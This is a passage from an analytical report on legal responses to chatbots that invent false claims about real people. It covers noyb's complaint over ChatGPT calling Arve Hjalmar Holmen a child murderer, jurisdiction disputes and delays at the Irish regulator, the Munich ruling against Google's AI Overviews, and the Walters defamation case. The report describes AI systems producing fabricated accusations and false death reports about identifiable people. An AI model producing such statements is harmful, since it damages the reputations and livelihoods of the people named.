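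### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

The third case involved a serious false accusation against Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with three sons and no public role. In August 2024, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, he asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer, which noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces, was that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he was serving 21 years, Norway's maximum sentence, for murdering them and attempting to murder his third son.

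Holmen has never faced a criminal charge. But Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the age gap in the story is close to the real one. These true details make the false story more believable and make clear which Arve Hjalmar Holmen it is about. He told the BBC he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

He wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb then filed the complaint on 20 March 2025. It rests on the accuracy principle alone, without the access and rectification claims of the earlier cases, and it asks the Norwegian authority for three things:

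- an order to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen;
- a temporary limit on the processing of his data during the investigation;
- a fine.

OpenAI told the BBC that it was still reviewing the complaint, which concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved accuracy by adding web search. noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but argues that the false data may remain in the model itself. OpenAI also uses people's conversations for training by default, so the story might end up in a later model. In noyb's view, Holmen could be sure that the story was gone only if OpenAI retrained the entire model.

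noyb's own research weakens this argument. It went through newspaper archives and found nothing that linked Holmen's name to a murder. It also told the BBC that he had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and that ChatGPT had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". This looks like improvisation, not the recall of a false record. If so, what remains in the model is a tendency to make something up when it knows little about a name. Web search keeps that tendency in check by giving the model real text to work from, but it may return whenever the model answers without searching.

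The true details are harder to explain, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* raises difficult questions about them. noyb published a screenshot of the answer but not the full chat history, although Holmen had asked about his brother and other things in the same chat context. noyb acknowledges that anything he typed there could have shaped the story. It says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was off. It also says that the answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but it gave The Decoder no evidence of this. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not get the same story from any of them.

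That failure proves little by itself, since ChatGPT had changed by then and its answers vary anyway. The missing history is a more serious gap. Some of the matches could also be luck, because the name is recognisably Norwegian and Trondheim is one of the country's largest cities. The answer also first describes Holmen as the father of two boys and only later mentions a third.

None of this changes the main point against OpenAI, that ChatGPT made a false and very damaging statement about an identifiable man. The source of the true details matters more for the remedy. If Holmen supplied them himself, there is less reason to think that the model holds data about him, and an order to fine-tune it would achieve less.

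### Why noyb named the American company

The complaint is against OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco, not OpenAI's Irish company. This was meant to prevent the GDPR's one-stop-shop mechanism from moving the case from Norway to the Irish regulator, which noyb accuses of "protection by inaction".

noyb argues that the people who decide how the model uses personal data work in the United States. The Irish office opened in September 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, in a building that rents space to new businesses. noyb found 22 employees there on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer service. Even if the Irish company did make some decisions, noyb says, it would only be a joint controller, and Article 26(3) of the GDPR allows a person to pursue either one.

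Olejnik had used a similar argument in Poland. Gawronski cited a 2019 decision in which the French authority fined Google itself because Google's Irish company had no power to decide how the data were used.

A LinkedIn search is weak evidence, but the conclusion is believable because a small sales office is unlikely to be designing language models. The legal argument is less convincing, because Article 26(3) determines whom a person can pursue, but not necessarily which authority leads. noyb also claimed that the Garante had attached no importance to the Irish office, citing the inquiry it opened into OpenAI's video generator Sora in March 2024. By the time noyb filed, however, the Garante had already published its decision to leave ChatGPT's continuing breaches to Ireland. The Irish authority was leading Holmen's case by June 2025, according to noyb's case log (2025).

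Hanff had more reason to complain than Olejnik or Schrems, at least judging by how false ChatGPT's statement about him was, but his only known formal step was the letter to OpenAI.

| Person | False statement | Step taken | Addressee | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanff | Died in 2019; invented obituary links | Formal letter, 2023 | OpenAI | Answers about his data and the false death; in his article, the destruction of ChatGPT |
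| Olejnik | Wrong title and date for a paper; articles he did not write | Complaint, August 2023 | Polish authority | Access, correction, OpenAI's impact assessment |
| Schrems | Wrong date of birth | Complaint through noyb, April 2024 | Austrian authority | Investigation, full access, compliance with the GDPR, fine |
| Holmen | Murdered two sons and tried to kill a third | Complaint through noyb, March 2025 | Norwegian authority | Deletion of the output, fine-tuning, temporary limit on processing, fine |

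## How regulators and courts have answered

No decision on any of the three complaints was publicly known by December 2026. In March, a court overturned Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, Cross-Border Data Forum reported. The clearest European ruling so far on false statements by a language model concerns Google, and the Munich civil court that issued it did not apply the GDPR.

### Where the three complaints stand

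The oldest case is in Poland, where the data protection authority announced an investigation on 20 September 2023, three weeks after Olejnik complained. According to CPO Magazine's *Another EU Investigation for ChatGPT Following Poland GDPR Complaint*, the authority does not normally announce investigations, and it expected this one to be difficult because the technology was new and OpenAI had no presence in the EU. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* noted in March 2025 that there was still no decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices* lists the case as "under deliberation" as of the day it was announced.

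Under the Rome court's reading of the law, jurisdiction over the Polish case passed to Ireland when OpenAI set up in Dublin. But an Italian judgment doesn't bind the Polish authority, and there is no sign that the authority has transferred the case.

Schrems's complaint about his birth date was with the Austrian authority for most of 2024. noyb had asked the authority not to apply the one-stop shop. On 23 May, less than four weeks after the filing, the authority tried to arrange a settlement with OpenAI and said it would otherwise send the case to Ireland. In July it barred noyb from seeing a letter from OpenAI, then conceded in August that the letter was not confidential. On 6 September it concluded that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed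 it. That is the last entry in the case log, where noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late 2025.

Holmen's complaint reached Ireland faster. The Norwegian authority confirmed receipt on the day of filing and sent updates in April and May 2025. The next update, on 30 June, came from the Irish authority, which had taken over as lead. In late November 2026, noyb listed the case as pending and had added no entry for 17 months.

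### Why the cases take so long

Transferring a complaint slows it down because the first authority remains the complainant's point of contact, so messages go through two offices. Ekō's *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta* (2026) describes another Norwegian's complaint, from 2024, which ended up in Ireland in the same way as Holmen's. In April 2026 the Irish authority asked the complainant to consider an amicable resolution, which would have closed the case without a finding. The complainant refused, and had to ask the Norwegian authority to pass the refusal on. Ekō is a campaign group and its headline is an accusation, but the episode shows that a case can be two years old and still not be close to a ruling.

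The dispute over which company is the controller adds to the delay. To settle it properly, an authority would need to know who at OpenAI decides how the models use personal data, and most of that evidence is inside the company. In April 2026, in a case unrelated to hallucinations, Hanff complained to Malta's authority that Anthropic's desktop application had put files on his computer without consent. That Privacy Guy (2026) recounts that the authority sent the complaint to Ireland eight days later because Anthropic's privacy policy names its Irish company as the controller for Europe, and that it said its powers under the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law that covers access to people's devices, were limited to companies established in Malta. Relying on a privacy policy is quicker than investigating who makes the decisions, but less reliable, since the company writes the policy.

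Complaints in Dublin also face a queue. The Data Protection Commission (2026) received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734. According to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026), the total for 2026 was on course to pass 20,000, and about a quarter of the authority's 295 staff deal directly with complaints. That is roughly 220 new cases in 2025 for each of them. Chatbots add to the work because many people now use them to write their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer. Some paste in the chatbot's whole answer along with their own prompt.

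The surge can't explain everything, because the question of jurisdiction had already delayed Schrems's complaint by most of a year. The Irish authority also had time for other work on OpenAI. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how the authority reviewed the risk assessment for a new feature, ChatGPT Agent, asked for a demonstration and got OpenAI to improve the information for users before the European launch in July 2025. Such work may well protect more people than a ruling on one person's date of birth. But it leaves Schrems and Holmen without an answer on whether OpenAI broke the law, and other people with the same problem have no precedent to use.

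### The Munich ruling against Google

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes for the search results page. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the shop lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid and kept changing its name to avoid being traced. A second overview, six days later, added the claim that customers received surprise invoices after phone calls they could not remember.

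The first overview named both the publisher and a subsidiary. They said that Google's AI had confused them with other companies. One of the AI's sources was a law firm's warning, which was about a different business and did not mention either publisher.

Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

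On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the first letter, the regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned claims. Hanff and some reports, including Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026), date the ruling to 12 June, but the judgment itself is dated 28 May, and The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) first appeared on 9 June.

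The main dispute was whose statements these were. Under German case law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages need not act until someone points out an obvious infringement. A company that itself makes a false statement is directly liable, and a court can order it to stop whether or not it was at fault. Google argued that it was merely displaying third parties' information.

The court disagreed because the overview evaluated the results in its own words and under its own headings, including advice on what customers should do. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the claim that the publishers were connected to the other companies. The court attributed these claims to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) writes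 that the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was not.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had been lenient with search engines because they cannot check every page they list and because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to Google's overviews. Google could compare an overview with its source pages, and people can find things online without a summary. Leniency would also have left the publishers with little protection. They could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims, and Google would have had to act only on infringements that were obvious at a glance.

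Google also argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the listener could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link anyway, the feature would lose much of its claimed usefulness. This is the best part of the judgment, because Google can't easily promote a summary as a way to save time and then blame readers for not checking it.

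By the time of the ruling, the overviews had changed, and a newer one warned users not to confuse the shop with a similar but dubious business. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had given no binding undertaking and its algorithms might produce the old claims again. OpenAI has relied on a similar improvement in Holmen's case. Under the Munich court's reasoning, such an improvement would not be enough to end a claim.

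The court accepted that Google can in principle invoke freedom of expression, but gave that freedom little weight here because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction and because the criticism of the publishers rested on false factual claims. Security Management (2026) overstated the ruling when it reported that AI statements have no free speech protection under it.

This was a preliminary ruling by a court of first instance, and Google said it would appeal. German law here is still unsettled. The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) compares the judgment with a second German decision and finds that the courts take different approaches but both hold a provider liable for AI output that people understand as the provider's own statement. Another firm, Grünecker, expects in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* that regulation will favour "managed responsibility", which requires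 providers to have safeguards and respond to complaints, over publisher liability.

### Does the reasoning apply to chatbots?

In his June 2026 post on That Privacy Guy, Hanff acknowledges that the case was about search overviews but argues that it applies even more strongly to chatbots. He writes that if the overview is Google speaking, his conversation with Gemini was "Google speaking at the top of its lungs". He argues that a chatbot's paragraphs are even more obviously the company's own words than a short summary.

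He is right about authorship. The Munich court had to separate Google's statements from those of the linked websites, but when ChatGPT declared Hanff dead in 2023, it cited only articles that did not exist. Hanff would face as wide a gap in protection as the publishers, because no newspaper had printed his obituary and he could sue nobody but OpenAI.

Other parts of the reasoning fit a chatbot less well. The court assumed that Google could compare an overview with its sources, but a model that answers without searching has no set of pages to compare. The overview carried no warning in its text, while OpenAI warns ChatGPT's users about errors. Google could also remove overviews and still have a search engine, whereas a chatbot consists entirely of generated answers. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible but offered no evidence. OpenAI could make that argument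 more plausibly about ChatGPT.

A user can also steer a chatbot's answers. Hanff's post concerns Gemini's "confession" about favouring Donald Trump. He pressed Gemini repeatedly before it produced this, so a company could fairly say that he had helped to write it. That defence would not have worked for ChatGPT's statement about his death, which came in reply to a neutral request to say who he was.

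The biggest difference is the audience. Anyone who searched for the publisher and accepted Google's suggested word could see an overview about scams, whereas a chat usually has one reader, who may be the person it is about.

Hanff also stretches the ruling in two places. He writes that the court relied on research showing that few people click through to sources, but the judgment cites earlier case law about readers who look only at the front page. He also treats Gemini's tendency to avoid criticising Trump as Google's published content, as if the ruling covered it, but the injunction protects two companies from damaging claims about them and doesn't give the public a right to a balanced answer about world politics.

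### Defamation and data protection

The Munich publishers could not use the GDPR, because it protects only individuals. They relied instead on a German right that protects a company's reputation and works much like defamation law. An individual can use both kinds of law, but their requirements differ.

An American case shows how hard it can be to win a defamation claim. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After more prompts, it falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

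The court ruled for OpenAI for three independent reasons, which *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes at length. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

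On fault, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The court replied that under this theory no company could run a language model, however careful it was. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. He also did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading". Goldman points out that this standard favors OpenAI, which largely sets its industry's practices.

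| | Defamation in *Walters* | The Munich injunction | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone else have to see the statement? | Yes, and that reader's understanding matters | Yes; here, anyone who ran the search | No |
| Does the company have to be at fault? | Yes | No | Not for correction, but for a fine |
| Does the person have to prove harm? | Yes | Damage to reputation, but no financial loss | Not for correction, but for compensation |
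| What can the person get? | Damages | A ban on repeating the claims | Access, correction, erasure, compensation |

The two courts also took different views of the reader. In Georgia, the warnings and Riehl's experience with ChatGPT counted in OpenAI's favour, while the Munich court considered an ordinary user who reads the answer without checking it. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future. Inforrm (2026) expects the argument to weaken as people come to trust AI more. That seems likely, and *Walters* is a poor guide to a case in which the reader believed the answer.

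Hanff would probably lose a case like Walters's. Several other people asked ChatGPT about him and also read that he was dead, but they had seen his exchange on social media and knew he was alive, so they were no more deceived than Riehl. Common-law courts have traditionally held that a false report of someone's death is not defamatory in itself, because dying is not disgraceful. Hanff has not reported losing a client or a contract. In England he would have to show serious harm to his reputation, which Inforrm considers difficult when the only readers did not believe the statement.

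Hanff's hypothetical recruitment agency would make a stronger case. Its software would reject an applicant as dead regardless of any disclaimer, with no human reader to doubt the claim, and the applicant would lose a job. Neither court had to decide whether a false statement counts as published when only a machine receives it.

A German injunction would be easier to get than damages in Georgia, since Hanff would not have to prove fault or a financial loss. But the Munich court noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, and it did not apply the GDPR only because the publishers were companies. A judge hearing a claim by Hanff would therefore have to consider the GDPR first.

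The GDPR fits Hanff's case best because a complaint under it requires only that the statement be about him and wrong, regardless of who saw it or whether it hurt his reputation. The same is true for Holmen, who was the first to read the story about himself and complained before he knew of anyone who believed it.

A person can also take a GDPR claim directly to court. Article 79 lets them sue a controller in the country where they live, and the one-stop shop does not apply to courts. Olejnik, Schrems and Holmen all went to regulators instead, which is free and leaves the investigation to the authority, whereas a claimant in court has to pay for the lawsuit and gather the evidence. A lawsuit might still be faster, but the judge would have to decide whether blocking a person's name is an acceptable substitute for correcting what ChatGPT says about them, a question regulators have not yet answered.
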